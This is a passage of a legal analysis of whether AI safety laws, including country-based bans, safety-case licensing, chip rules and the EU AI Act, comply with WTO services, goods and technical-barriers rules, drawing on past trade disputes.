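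The United States and the EU have promised to let foreign developers sell computer services through a local subsidiary on much the same terms as from abroad, but China requires a joint venture for some of the activities it lists. None of the three has made a general promise to admit foreign engineers. A ban on remote access would therefore be easier to challenge than a refusal to let a developer's staff in to install a model.

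### National treatment

The national treatment duty in Article XVII also applies only in listed sectors. A rule breaches this duty if it changes the conditions of competition in favour of domestic suppliers, whether it treats foreign and domestic suppliers identically or differently.

The country-based ban fails this test for careful developers. A domestic company may sell once it files a safety case, but a company in an unlisted country may not, even with an equally good one. The importing country might argue that the foreign company's disadvantage comes from its home country's weak law. The United States made this kind of argument in support of Argentina, citing a footnote under which members need not compensate foreign suppliers for disadvantages inherent in being foreign. The Appellate Body replied that the footnote does not cover disadvantages caused by the importing country's own measure.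 Here the ban causes the disadvantage, since a developer from a country without AI law could otherwise sell.

Under the producer-based rule, everyone files the same document, so the legal risk lies in how the rule is applied. If domestic developers could show their training records to an inspector at their own offices but foreign developers had to hand over copies, the foreign companies would face a greater risk of leaks. *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* (2021) warns that compulsory access to source code and algorithms may breach national treatment, and that officials could pass what they learn to domestic competitors. The cost of translating a safety case, by contrast, is plausibly a disadvantage that comes with being foreign.

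### Licensing a foreign model

Governments can still regulate AI services. The WTO states in its introduction to the GATS that opening a sector does not mean deregulating it. Article VI governs how a member may run a licensing system in a listed sector, and the producer-based rule is such a system.

The importing country must administer its rules in a reasonable, objective and impartial way. It must decide on a complete application within a reasonable time and let a developer it refuses request a prompt and impartial review. Slow decisions could cause serious problems. If a regulator took eighteen months to review each model and developers replaced their models every six months, each model would be off the market before it was approved.

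Article VI also limits the content of licensing requirements and technical standards, but the limit is weaker than it first appears because a complaining country must show three things. First, the requirement undermines a specific commitment. Second, its criteria are unclear or subjective, they are more burdensome than the quality of the service requires, or the licensing procedure is itself a restriction. Third, nobody could reasonably have expected the requirement when the member made its commitment. An exporting country would say that no one in 1994 foresaw safety cases for chatbots. The importing country would answer that governments have always licensed dangerous activities, and that these include supplying a model that can help design a pathogen.

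A panel judging compliance must take account of international standards that the importing country applies. The standards must come from bodies open to all WTO members, so a standard written by a closed group of allies would not qualify. In 2021, 67 members, including the United States, the EU and China, agreed on further licensing rules to add to their schedules. These rules call for objective and transparent criteria but contain no general test of whether a requirement is more burdensome than necessary.

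### Recognising some foreign regimes

A government that defended a country list would probably turn to Article VII, which lets a member rely on foreign regulators. It is the part of the GATS most favourable to such a list, though it comes with conditions. They apply in this order:

1. The member has its own standards for authorising, licensing or certifying service suppliers. It may accept requirements met, or licences granted, in a particular country as satisfying those standards. It can do this by agreement with that country or on its own initiative.
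2. If it acts by agreement, it must give other interested members an adequate opportunity to join the agreement or negotiate a comparable one. If it acts on its own, it must give any other member an adequate opportunity to show that its requirements and licences deserve the same recognition.
3. It may not use recognition to discriminate between countries in applying its standards, or as a disguised restriction on trade.
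4. It must promptly notify the WTO's Council for Trade in Services of new recognition measures, and announce negotiations early enough for others to ask to take part.
5. Wherever appropriate, it should base recognition on criteria agreed multilaterally.

Mattoo reads this as permission to recognise some members' standards and not others', even though suppliers from the recognised countries then have easier access. An importing country could therefore accept Country B's safety approvals now and Country C's only after C has proved its case. "Adequate opportunity" does not guarantee recognition, but it does seem to require published criteria, a procedure that any member can start, and a decision on the merits. If the importing country listed an ally whose safety law was still a bill, but refused another country because its law was still a bill, it would repeat Argentina's mistake of rewarding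 countries that had only begun to negotiate.

The example law's country-based ban has a more basic difficulty with Article VII, because it gives a developer in an unlisted country no other way to qualify. Recognition normally saves a supplier from proving the same thing twice. A doctor whose foreign degree a country does not recognise can usually still sit that country's examination. An exporting country could fairly argue that Article VII permits a country to simplify licensing for some suppliers but not to bar all the others. It could add that the article refers to licensing suppliers, while a safety case assesses a particular model.

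Past practice offers little guidance. By early 1999, according to Mattoo, members had notified 21 recognition measures, and all but one concerned educational degrees and professional qualifications. The exception was an arrangement between the EU and Switzerland on proof of insurers' solvency. It is the closest of the 21 to AI safety because it relies on a foreign authority's continuing supervision of companies, rather than on a qualification that one person earned in the past.

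The EU's data protection law is a more familiar comparison. It lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection the EU has judged adequate and restricts transfers to others. *International Trade Law and Data Ethics* notes that this arrangement may breach most-favoured-nation treatment. It is still milder than the country-based ban, because a company in an unlisted country can receive data under approved contract terms.

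An AI law could accept safety approvals from listed countries and let developers from anywhere else file a safety case directly. This would keep much of the administrative saving that makes a list attractive, and a careful developer in a country with weak rules could still sell in the importing country. Developers from unlisted countries would have more paperwork, so the importing country would still have to give their governments a genuine chance to qualify for the list.

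## Do the goods rules forbid excluding chips and AI devices by country?

The goods rules forbid the country-based ban more clearly than the services rules do. GATT Article XI prohibits import bans on any product, even if the importing country has not listed it and no like product exists. The ban also breaches most-favoured-nation treatment under Article I. The closest precedent is a 1952 ruling on a Belgian law that sorted foreign countries by their welfare systems. The producer-based rule is more likely to be lawful, at least for devices, because Article III:4, the national treatment rule for regulations, lets a government be as strict with imports as it is with domestic products.

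### A sales rule or an import ban?

A government can keep a household robot off the market by banning its sale or by stopping it at customs. Article III:4 covers laws that affect a product's sale, purchase, transport, distribution or use inside the country. Article XI covers import bans and restrictions, but not duties, taxes and other charges, which have their own limits.

A country complaining under Article XI only has to show that the importing country bans or restricts the import, while one complaining under Article III:4 has to show that its product is like a domestic product and is treated worse.

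Many laws restrict sales and imports together. A note to Article III says that a rule applying to both an imported product and the like domestic product counts as an internal rule, even if customs officers enforce it at the border. France's ban on making, selling and importing asbestos is the standard example. Canada argued that the import ban belonged under Article XI, since France no longer produced asbestos. The panel applied Article III:4 instead, because the ban itself had caused French production to stop.

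This note does not cover the country-based ban because no domestic product faces an equivalent ban, so Article XI applies. If a panel applied Article III:4 instead, the importing country would probably still lose, as it would under the national treatment rule for services.

The producer-based rule fits the note much better, unless a panel regards it as process-based. In the early 1990s, two GATT panels considered American bans on tuna from countries whose fishing methods killed too many dolphins. They held that the note covers only rules about products as such, and that the fishing method did not affect tuna as a product. They therefore applied Article XI and ruled against the United States. The GATT's member governments never adopted either report. *Trade Commitments, Legitimate Regulation, and Extraterritoriality* (Vidigal and Donoghue, 2025) shows how the WTO's Appellate Body later abandoned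 the same panels' narrow reading of the general exceptions, beginning with the shrimp-turtle case. That change did not settle whether process-based rules belong under Article III:4 or Article XI.

The wording of Article III:4 favours a broader reading than the tuna panels gave it, since a law that forbids selling a product because of how it was made does affect its sale. In a 2014 dispute over seal products, the WTO Appellate Body applied Article III:4 to EU rules that depended partly on who had hunted the seal and why. Compassion in World Farming's *The Impact of the World Trade Organisation Rules on Animal Welfare* (2015) questions the conventional view that a country may ban a cruel farming practice at home but must accept imports produced that way.

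A safety case could contain both kinds of requirement. Tests of whether a robot obeys a command to injure someone concern the product. Evidence about how the developer protected the model from theft during training concerns the process, and may show nothing about how the robot behaves. An importing country that wanted to stay under Article III:4 would be safer if it asked mainly for evidence about the product.

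### Belgium's levy on countries without family allowances

Belgian employers had to pay into a fund for their workers' family allowances. A 1939 royal order imposed a matching cost on foreign goods bought by the Belgian state, provinces and municipalities. The public buyer deducted a percentage from the price, 7.5 per cent by the time of the ruling, and the money went to the fund. Norway's 1951 GATT complaint, *Belgian Tax (Allocation familiale)*, described the aim as putting Belgian and foreign producers "on the same competitive level".

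Goods were exempt from the levy if they came from a country with a comparable scheme. The order, which GATT's *Report on Belgian Family Allowances* (1952) reprints, required the foreign law to cover all or most employers, contributions to reach at least 80 per cent of the Belgian level, and employers to pay them for their entire staff. The labour ministry then listed the countries that qualified. France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom obtained exemptions.

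Norway asked Belgium in 1949 for an exemption from its family allowance levy, arguing that Norway's own social laws cost employers just as much, but Belgium repeatedly refused. Denmark told the other GATT countries that it had no family allowances of the Belgian type, but that its taxes and employer contributions burdened producers just as heavily. A country that controlled AI through strict liability in the courts, without licensing, could make the same complaint about a list limited to countries with licensing.

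The panel classified the levy as an internal charge, because the buyer deducted it when paying for the goods rather than at the border. Article I covers internal charges too, so once Belgium had exempted some countries' products, it had to exempt like products from every GATT country "unconditionally". Whether a country's family allowances met the Belgian requirements "would be irrelevant", and the panel did not compare the welfare systems.

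Belgium still had a possible defense under a transitional rule that excused laws older than the GATT if they left the government no choice. But it admitted exempting one country whose scheme did not fully qualify, so the panel was not satisfied that the law was mandatory. Inconsistent treatment later caused a similar problem for Argentina's tax list.

The panel concluded that the law breached Article I and possibly the national treatment rule on taxes. It found that the law rested on a concept "difficult to reconcile with the spirit of the General Agreement", but warned that the legal issues would make a very definite ruling difficult. According to GATT's *Summary Record of the Fourteenth Meeting* (1952), the member countries adopted the report on 7 November, and Belgium's delegate promised to try to carry out its recommendation.

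The example law's country-based ban has the same structure, with AI safety law in place of family allowances and a refusal in place of a 7.5 per cent deduction. Its list of countries would therefore breach Article I too. An importing country could argue that its AI law protects people from danger, while Belgium was equalising costs, but that difference matters only under the general exceptions. Belgium never invoked them, as Vidigal and Donoghue note, so the panel did not consider whether a good enough aim could excuse the breach.

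### Does every condition about a country's policy breach Article I?

Later tribunals have disagreed about how much the word "unconditionally" forbids. In 1998, the panel in *Indonesia – Autos* wrote that a tax or customs benefit could not depend on anything unrelated to the imported product itself. Read literally, this would stop a country even from requiring importers themselves to meet some condition to get a benefit.

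Two years later, Japan relied on this reading in *Canada – Autos*. Canada normally charged a 6.1 per cent duty on cars, but let certain manufacturers import them duty-free if they also built cars in Canada and met targets for local production and content. Canada had closed the list of eligible companies in 1989. The WTO panel rejected Japan's argument, saying that a benefit may have conditions as long as they do not discriminate between products by origin. But it added that a member may not make the benefit depend on the "situation or conduct" of the exporting countries, which would rule out a list of countries based on their AI laws.

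Canada lost anyway, because its conditions favoured some countries in practice. General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and Volvo could import cars duty-free, but each imported only its own cars and those of related companies. Toyota, Honda and BMW were not eligible. According to 1997 figures that Japan submitted and Canada disputed, 96 per cent of car imports from Sweden entered duty-free, compared with just under 3 per cent of those from Japan. The WTO Appellate Body upheld the finding of a breach, but did not rule on the "situation or conduct" interpretation because nobody had appealed it.

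The seals case produced a different test. The EU banned most seal products but admitted those from traditional hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities. Nearly all of Greenland's products qualified, while most of Canada's and Norway's did not. The WTO Appellate Body held that Article I forbids a condition only if it harms the competitive opportunities of like products from some member. *The Appellate Body ruling in Seals* (2014), a legal commentary, reads this as an implicit rejection of a stricter interpretation a panel had adopted in a dispute over EU tariff preferences. *Belgian Family Allowances and the challenge of origin-based discrimination* (2005) had asked whether the 1952 panel interpreted "unconditionally" correctly.

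The two tests could lead to different results for a mild condition. Suppose the importing country let robots use a faster customs lane if their home government had named an office to receive accident reports. The condition depends on the government's conduct, so it would fail under *Canada – Autos*. It might pass the seals test if the faster lane saved only a few minutes and did not affect competition. The seals test is probably the better guide, since it is more recent and comes from the Appellate Body. But the country-based ban would fail even the seals test, because it takes away all of an unlisted country's opportunities to compete.

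The importing country might reply that the exporting government caused the harm by failing to pass an AI law. *The Appellate Body ruling in Seals* does require the harm to result from the design, structure and expected operation of the measure, not from outside conditions. In that case, the way Canada organised its own hunt could have been such a condition. But the country-based ban makes the foreign government's policy the test in the importing country's law, so that policy is hardly an outside condition.

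The argument works better for the producer-based rule. If Country C forbade its developers to show safety records to foreign officials, few of its robots would qualify, and the importing country could reasonably blame C's secrecy law. If the panel disagreed, the importing country's good reasons for requiring safety cases would count only under the general exceptions, as with services. In the seals case, the Appellate Body held that harmful effects are not excused under Articles I and III:4 just because they stem from a legitimate regulatory distinction.

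### Can a missing safety case make two robots unlike?

The importing country could also argue that a robot with a safety case and one without are not "like products". Panels usually compare goods by their physical properties, end uses, consumers' tastes and habits, and tariff classification, but they must also consider any other relevant evidence.

In *EC – Asbestos* (2001), Canada argued that chrysotile asbestos was "like" the PVA, cellulose and glass fibres replacing it. The panel agreed, because the fibres could replace one another in a small number of uses. It refused to consider the cancer risk when deciding likeness, fearing that this would make the general exception for health redundant.

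The WTO Appellate Body reversed the panel. International bodies had recognised chrysotile as a carcinogen since 1977, and experts put the death rate for the cancers it causes at close to 100 per cent. The Appellate Body treated this toxicity as a defining physical property. It also reasoned that risk could affect what people buy, because a manufacturer choosing a fibre would consider its customers' fears, possible lawsuits and the cost of protecting its workers. Because the fibres were physically so different, Canada had a heavy burden to show that they were like, and it failed to meet it. Canada also failed to show that cement products containing asbestos were like those containing the substitutes, although the two shared a tariff classification.

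The ruling would help an importing country that had tested a robot and found it dangerous. If one robot injured people in a tenth of trials and a competing robot injured no one, a panel could consider this difference part of the robots' nature and quality, even though it came from their software.

A missing safety case is much weaker evidence of danger than the decades of research showing that the asbestos fibre itself causes cancer. Two robots can contain the same model and behave identically even if only one maker has filed the documents. The regulator knows less about the other robot, but that does not establish that it is more dangerous.

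The importing country has a better argument based on consumers' habits if, as with chatbots, it can show that buyers such as hospitals avoid undocumented products. It cannot assume this, because people do buy risky things, such as tobacco, which the Appellate Body mentioned. Nor could it cite the lack of sales of undocumented robots while its own law forbids them. An exporting country may use evidence from other markets, or evidence of demand that the law suppresses.

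| Criterion | Asbestos and substitute fibres | Robots with and without a safety case | Identical chips from listed and unlisted countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical properties | Very different, because asbestos is a known carcinogen | Possibly identical, unless tests show different behaviour | Identical |
| End uses | Shared in a small number of uses | Usually the same | Identical |
| Consumers' tastes and habits | Probably affected by the cancer risk | Possibly affected by insurance and liability | No reason related to safety to prefer either |
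| Tariff classification | Different | The same | The same |

Even if a panel finds that the two robots are "like" products, the producer-based rule does not automatically breach Article III:4. The panel compares the treatment of imported robots as a group with that of like domestic robots as a group. If foreign makers can obtain a safety case as easily as domestic makers, the rule may well comply. But if the requirement puts imported robots at a disadvantage as a group, the importing country needs an exception.

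A finding that the robots are not "like" products would not make the country-based ban lawful, because Article XI has no likeness test. As with services, it also would not resolve the complaint of a careful maker in an unlisted country.

### Why chips are the hardest case

Suppose a company makes the same AI chip in two factories, one in Country B, which has a strict AI law, and one in Country C, which has none. The chips have the same circuits, speed and defects. If Country C passed an AI law, its chips would stay the same. *EC – Asbestos* therefore does not help the importing country, because the chips pose the same risk.

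Turning away chips from C while admitting identical ones from B does not protect residents from anything the chips do. The importing country might argue that powerful chips are dangerous because people can use them to train dangerous models, but that is true of the chips from both factories. Once a chip enters the importing country, that country's own law governs anyone who uses it there to build a model for sale.

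The country-based ban on chips would therefore breach Article XI because it bans imports. It would also breach Article I because it gives Country B's chips an advantage it denies to like chips from Country C. If the importing country also makes such chips and allows their sale, Country C could add a national treatment claim in case the panel treated the ban as an internal rule.

As pressure on Country C's government, the ban would also be poorly aimed at careless model developers. C may have a chip factory but no frontier developers, while a country that trains dangerous models but makes no chips would lose nothing.

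If a producer-based rule instead required location verification in every chip, foreign or domestic, a factory in Country C could comply without waiting for its parliament to pass a law. Chips with and without the feature might still be like products, since they would serve the same purposes for most buyers. If so, the rule's legality under Article III:4 would depend on whether it put imported chips at a disadvantage, for example by requiring a patented design that only domestic manufacturers could license.

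## When is an AI safety requirement a technical regulation, and what follows?

An AI safety requirement is a technical regulation if it is mandatory and concerns a product's characteristics or a production method related to them. A rule about how a household robot behaves qualifies, and so, probably, does a rule about how the developer trained the robot's model if the training shaped that behaviour. The WTO Appellate Body has never settled how closely a production method must relate to the product's characteristics. A technical regulation must satisfy the TBT Agreement as well as the GATT. The producer-based rule can satisfy both if the importing country applies it evenly and demands no more than the rule's objective requires.

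### Characteristics and related production methods

The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* defines a technical regulation as a mandatory document that "lays down product characteristics or their related processes and production methods". The document must apply to an identifiable group of products but need not name them, so a rule covering "any machine containing a frontier model" is specific enough. It can also prohibit a characteristic, as France did when it required products to contain no asbestos.

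The Appellate Body considered the word "related" in the seals dispute. The panel had treated the EU's rules as a technical regulation, but the Appellate Body reversed that finding in 2014 because the hunter's identity is not a characteristic of a sealskin hat. It said that a production method is "related" to a product's characteristics only if it has a "sufficient nexus" with them, but it declined to decide whether the EU's hunting conditions had one, since the parties had hardly argued the point.

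Training produces the model weights that determine what the robot does, whereas a sealskin hat is the same whoever shot the seal. Some parts of a safety case would therefore pass the nexus test more easily than others.

| What the importing country requires | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| The robot refuses commands to injure people | Product characteristic |
| The developer removes weapons research from the training data | Probably a related production method, because it changes what the model can do |
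| The developer protects the model from theft during training | Doubtful, because the finished robot may be identical |
| The developer lets staff report safety worries anonymously | Probably neither |
| An approved laboratory tests the robot before sale | Conformity assessment procedure, which has its own rules |
| The developer's home country has an adequate AI law | Probably neither |

A country that wanted a broader reading of "product characteristic" could cite the panel in Malaysia's palm oil case, which treated a fuel's eligibility to count as renewable energy as a product characteristic. By the same reasoning, being "safely developed" might be a characteristic of an AI system.

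Labelling requirements are easier to classify because the definition also covers those that apply to "a product, process or production method", without the word "related". If the importing country required only that robots carry a label stating whether the developer had filed a safety case, the rule would probably be a technical regulation, even if the safety case dealt entirely with office security.

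The country-based ban probably falls outside the definition, since a home government's laws have even less to do with the product than a hunter's identity does. An exporting country could reply that the panel should read the example law as a whole, including the safety-case requirement, but it would gain little from winning this argument because the ban breaches the GATT anyway. The border charge also fits the definition poorly, because a maker can ignore the safety requirement and still sell by paying the charge. The TBT Agreement therefore matters most for the producer-based rule.

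### A robot but not a chatbot

The agreement excludes services, so it can cover a robot with a built-in AI model or a chip with location verification, but not a chatbot hosted on a foreign server.

Governments have used this limit to deflect complaints. South Korea once told the TBT Committee, where members discuss each other's product rules, that its standard for a wireless internet platform was a technical interface standard and belonged under the GATS (Lachmann 2025, *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*). Lachmann also reports that China argued that data storage and cross-border transfers were outside the TBT Agreement, and that it had notified its regulation only "to show good will". Lachmann finds that governments have not raised such objections recently, even when the complaint concerned the EU AI Act. But a government that answers questions in the committee concedes nothing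 for a later dispute, so a panel would still have to decide the issue.

Because of this limit, the same model gets different legal protection when it is sold in a robot than when it is accessed remotely. If the importing country demands an excessive safety case for the robot, the exporting country can challenge the demand as unnecessary, even if domestic makers face it too. If the demand applies to remote access, the exporting country has to rely on the licensing rules of the GATS, which are weaker and mostly apply only in sectors that the importing country has listed.

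### Unequal effects and the reasons for them

Article 2.1 of the TBT Agreement requires both most-favoured-nation and national treatment. Unlike the corresponding GATT articles, it leaves room for the importing country's regulatory reasons. The complaining country must show that the products are alike and that the rule harms the imports' chances to compete. The rule still complies if the harm comes exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction. In 2012, the Appellate Body developed this test in three disputes over American laws. The United States lost all three in the original proceedings.

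In *US – Clove Cigarettes*, Indonesia challenged a US ban on cigarettes with flavours such as clove, fruit and candy. Congress wanted to stop young people from starting to smoke, but it exempted menthol. Most clove cigarettes on the American market came from Indonesia, while American companies made nearly all the menthol ones. The Appellate Body accepted this aim but noted that menthol also masks the harshness of tobacco and makes it easier to start smoking. The United States replied that a menthol ban could send large numbers of smokers in withdrawal to clinics and create a black market. The Appellate Body was not persuaded, because menthol smokers could still buy ordinary cigarettes. The two governments settled in 2014, and the clove ban remained in place.

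A country could repeat this mistake by exempting AI models released before a certain date from its law. If domestic companies had made most of those models, and the models were as dangerous as the newer foreign ones, the date would look much like the menthol exemption. The country would need a safety reason for the exemption, such as years of use without accidents.

*US – Tuna II* was about the label "dolphin-safe". Mexican boats often caught tuna by chasing dolphins and encircling them with nets, and the United States denied the label to tuna caught this way. In the eastern tropical Pacific, it also required certification that no dolphin had died or suffered serious injury. Boats using other methods elsewhere did not need that certification, although some of those methods kill dolphins too. The Appellate Body held that the United States had not calibrated its conditions to the risk to dolphins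 in different parts of the ocean.

The United States revised the rule in 2013 and lost again in 2015. In 2016, it began requiring stronger evidence from fisheries that posed a higher risk to dolphins. A WTO arbitrator let Mexico retaliate by about $163 million a year because of the 2013 version, but the Appellate Body accepted the 2016 version in 2018. The United States could therefore keep denying its dolphin-safe label to Mexican tuna caught by setting nets around dolphins.

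The final tuna ruling suggests that a government may demand stronger proof where the risk is greater. An importing country that distrusts some foreign regulators might therefore accept a maker's own test results if a competent regulator supervises the maker, and require independent testing if none does. It would need evidence that robots from unsupervised makers are more dangerous. It would also have to give a careful maker from a country without an AI law a way to sell its robots there, which the country-based ban does not do.

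In *US – COOL*, Canada and Mexico challenged a US rule requiring shops to label beef and pork with the countries where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Meat companies had to track every animal through the supply chain, and the cheapest way to do so was to buy only American livestock. The Appellate Body found the burden on foreign livestock arbitrary because the labels gave shoppers less information than companies had to record. Labels were often vague or inaccurate, and much of the meat, including everything restaurants served, didn't need one. After the United States lost again over a revised rule, arbitrators authorised retaliation of about $1 billion a year, and Congress repealed the requirement for beef and pork in December 2015.

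A requirement to submit a safety case could have the same defect. Suppose a regulator demands complete records of a model's training, which domestic developers keep in the required format and foreign developers would have to reconstruct. If its inspectors read only a ten-page summary, the regulator would struggle to explain why it needed the full records.

### No more restrictive than necessary

Under Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement, a technical regulation may not restrict trade more than is necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective, taking account of the risks of not fulfilling it. The article lists national security, human health and safety, the environment and the prevention of deception, but other objectives can also qualify. India once told the TBT Committee that its measures fell outside the agreement because they served national security. According to Lachmann, the United States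 pointed out that the agreement already lists national security as a legitimate objective.

A panel considers how much the rule contributes to its objective, how much it restricts trade, and how serious the consequences of not achieving the objective would be. It then usually compares the rule with alternatives. The exporting country has to propose one that restricts trade less, is reasonably available and achieves as much, which is difficult in practice. In 2018, a panel rejected complaints against Australia's law on plain tobacco packaging because higher taxes and the other proposed alternatives would not have contributed as much to reducing smoking.

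An importing country has a stronger case when the risk is catastrophic. If a model might help someone start an epidemic, even a small reduction in the probability could justify a heavy burden on trade. The agreement's preamble also recognises that members may protect life at the level they consider appropriate, so an exporting country can't simply argue that the importing country should tolerate more danger. But Article 2.2 directs panels to consider available scientific and technical information, so a government could not use evidence about biological design tools to justify rules for household robots if it had no evidence that the robots create the same risk.

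The exporting country's best alternative would probably be a narrower safety case, in which the regulator tests the finished robot instead of inspecting the training records. Article 2.8 supports this proposal because it requires members to regulate by performance rather than design wherever appropriate. The importing country could answer that a model may behave differently in a test than in a home, and that a few hundred trials can't rule out a rare failure. That answer is strong for a general-purpose model with hidden abilities but weaker for a robot vacuum cleaner that can do little harm whatever its model outputs.

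An importing country would be unwise to give competitiveness as its objective. Article 2.2 does not list protecting domestic firms from cheaper rivals, and official statements about levelling costs would make the safety objective harder to believe. Article 2.3 also forbids members to keep a technical regulation if the reasons for it no longer exist or a less restrictive rule would now work, so a threshold based on training computation might need revision every year.

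### Which AI standards count?

If a relevant international standard exists or is nearly complete, Article 2.4 requires members to use it as a basis for their technical regulations, unless it would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to fulfil the objective. A rule that follows the standard and pursues a listed objective is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, although an exporting country can try to rebut that presumption.

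The EU lost a dispute with Peru over this duty in 2002 because it reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, although an international food standard let sellers of other species use the word with a qualifier. The Appellate Body also decided that the complaining country must prove that the standard is effective and appropriate for the importing country's objective.

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards and reports that companies do not know which to follow. The standards most likely to qualify under Article 2.4 come from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). By August 2025, the committee had published 37 standards and was working on 47 more.

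The best-known international AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, including responsibilities, risk assessment and internal audits. It leaves the organisation to decide how much risk to accept. It sets no limit on dangerous capabilities and prescribes no test for them, so a company could follow it and still release a model that gives useful help to someone building a biological weapon.

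An exporting country might argue that certification under ISO/IEC 42001 should be enough for entry. If the importing country's objective is to prevent catastrophe, it would have a good reply, which is that a sound management process does not establish that a particular model is safe. But Article 2.4 also refers to the "relevant parts" of a standard, so the importing country would be on safer legal ground if it used the ISO/IEC vocabulary and risk-management steps where they fit and added its own tests for dangerous capabilities, though it could not count on the presumption for those tests.

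As under the GATS, a standard written by a closed group of governments would not count as an international standard under Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement. In *US – Tuna II*, Mexico argued that the United States should have followed the definition of "dolphin-safe" from a regional dolphin agreement. The Appellate Body found that the agreement was not an international standardising body because new countries could join only if the existing parties agreed to invite them. A standard from the International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues propose would count only if every WTO member's relevant body could join on equal terms.

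Following European AI standards would not give the EU the presumption either, because CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations preparing them, are regional bodies under the TBT Agreement. ETUC's *Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports on the committee within CEN and CENELEC that is doing this work.

### Accepting foreign rules and foreign tests

Under Article 2.7, members must give "positive consideration" to accepting another member's technical regulations as equivalent, even if these differ from their own, provided the regulations adequately fulfil the importing country's objectives. The duty is weak because a government can seriously consider a request and still refuse it. But the article lets the importing country accept approvals from trusted regimes as part of the producer-based rule, as it could for services.

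The duties on testing and approval, in Articles 5 and 6, are more demanding. The regulator must give foreign makers access to testing and approval on terms no less favourable than those for domestic makers in a comparable situation, and its procedures may not be stricter than it needs to be adequately confident that the product complies. It may ask only for information it needs to assess the product and set fees. It must protect foreign companies' confidential information as well as it protects domestic companies', which is important if a safety case describes how a model works.

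A provision written in 1994 suits AI products well. If a maker changes a product after approval, the regulator must limit the new assessment to what it needs to decide whether it can still be confident in the product. A robot maker that corrects a spelling mistake in a menu should not have to repeat the entire safety case. Replacing the model could justify repeating it, because a new model could change every behaviour the regulator tested.

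Article 6 requires members to accept the results of foreign conformity assessments "whenever possible", if they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. The importing country may first consult on whether the foreign laboratories are competent, and it may accept results only from laboratories that the exporting government has designated. The article encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition agreements but does not require them to conclude any.

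### Warning other governments

A member must notify other members of a draft technical regulation if it may significantly affect trade and either no relevant international standard exists or the draft departs from the existing one. The example law would meet these conditions. The importing country would have to publish a notice, describe the products covered and the law's objective, and give other members reasonable time to comment while it could still change the draft.

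In an urgent case, such as a newly discovered way to make household robots attack people, a government may adopt a rule without prior notice, but it must then notify the rule immediately and accept comments.

Members must normally also leave a reasonable interval between publishing a rule and enforcing it, so that foreign producers can adapt. In the clove cigarettes dispute, the United States had allowed three months, and the Appellate Body upheld a finding that it should normally have allowed at least six. Six months could be long enough for an AI developer to replace the model that prompted the rule.

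### The EU AI Act as a producer-based rule

The EU AI Act is the main existing law of this type. It binds foreign developers, which it calls providers, if they put an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, and in some cases if people in the EU use only the system's output. Foreign providers of high-risk systems and of most general-purpose models must appoint a representative in the EU.

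The Act bans some practices and regulates "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls a safety function in a medical device. Providers of these systems must manage risks, document the design and allow human oversight. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, including testing for systemic risk and reporting serious incidents, but do not need approval before release. In that respect the Act is more lenient than the example law.

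None of these duties depends on whether the provider's home country has an AI law, but the laboratory's country matters for testing. A laboratory outside the EU may certify high-risk systems only if it meets equivalent requirements and its country has an agreement with the EU, so even a competent laboratory cannot qualify without an agreement. An exporting country could argue that this falls short of accepting foreign results "whenever possible". The EU would reply that Article 6 lets it first settle questions of competence with the other government.

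The effect on trade is smaller than it may seem, because many providers are allowed to assess their own systems. Among the high-risk uses that the Act lists, only biometric systems currently need an outside assessment body, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. For products such as medical devices, the law for that type of product determines whether an outside body is needed.

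The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. AI in machinery will instead come under the EU's machinery law, with equivalent safety requirements due by 2 August 2028. The EU attributed the delay mainly to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. A regulator that wants safety cases for frontier models could easily face a similar delay, because it would have even fewer finished standards to rely on.

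A transitional rule in the Act resembles the exemption in *US – Clove Cigarettes*. If a provider lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it may keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Established American companies benefit as much as European ones, so a complaint that the rule favours domestic firms looks weak. A country whose companies entered the market later might have a better most-favoured-nation claim if it could show that the older systems were just as risky.

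Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, examines the EU AI Act's bans, including those on systems that manipulate vulnerable people or assign social scores. She treats the Act as a technical regulation because it applies to products that use AI, sets their characteristics according to risk, and is mandatory. She concludes that the bans could conflict with both the TBT Agreement and the GATS, but no WTO member has brought a case.

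Under the GATS, the EU's bans could count as quotas of zero, since the EU has opened computer services without limits. Under the TBT Agreement, the dispute would probably be about necessity. An exporting country might propose that the EU let companies sell a social scoring system with strict limits on its use. The EU could reply that limits would not protect people's rights as well as a ban does. The EU would also have to show that protecting fundamental rights is a legitimate objective. It seems likely to succeed, because the list of objectives in Article 2.2 is not exhaustive.

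A ban on frontier models that lack safety cases has a more familiar objective, human safety, but it would exclude products with many harmless uses. Whether a less restrictive alternative is available would therefore matter more than it does for social scoring.

Sekine (2024), in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, is more sceptical that WTO law can answer such questions and considers its rules unsuited to a new technology like AI. The difficulties over remote services and training methods support this view. But for a robot that hurts people, the questions under the TBT Agreement are ones that regulators of cars and toys have answered for decades.

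### What members have said about AI rules

WTO members have mostly discussed AI as part of electronic commerce. Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, notes that they also discuss technical rules for AI and other digital products in the TBT Committee. A government can raise a "specific trade concern" there about another member's draft or enacted law without starting a formal dispute.

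The EU notified its draft AI Act in November 2021, and China raised a concern with eight points the following March. China wanted a narrower definition of AI systems and objected that authorities could demand access to source code. The EU answered that its definition built on the one used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and that authorities would need to give reasons for requesting source code. China later stopped asking for a new definition and questioned the testing procedures and the size of the penalties.

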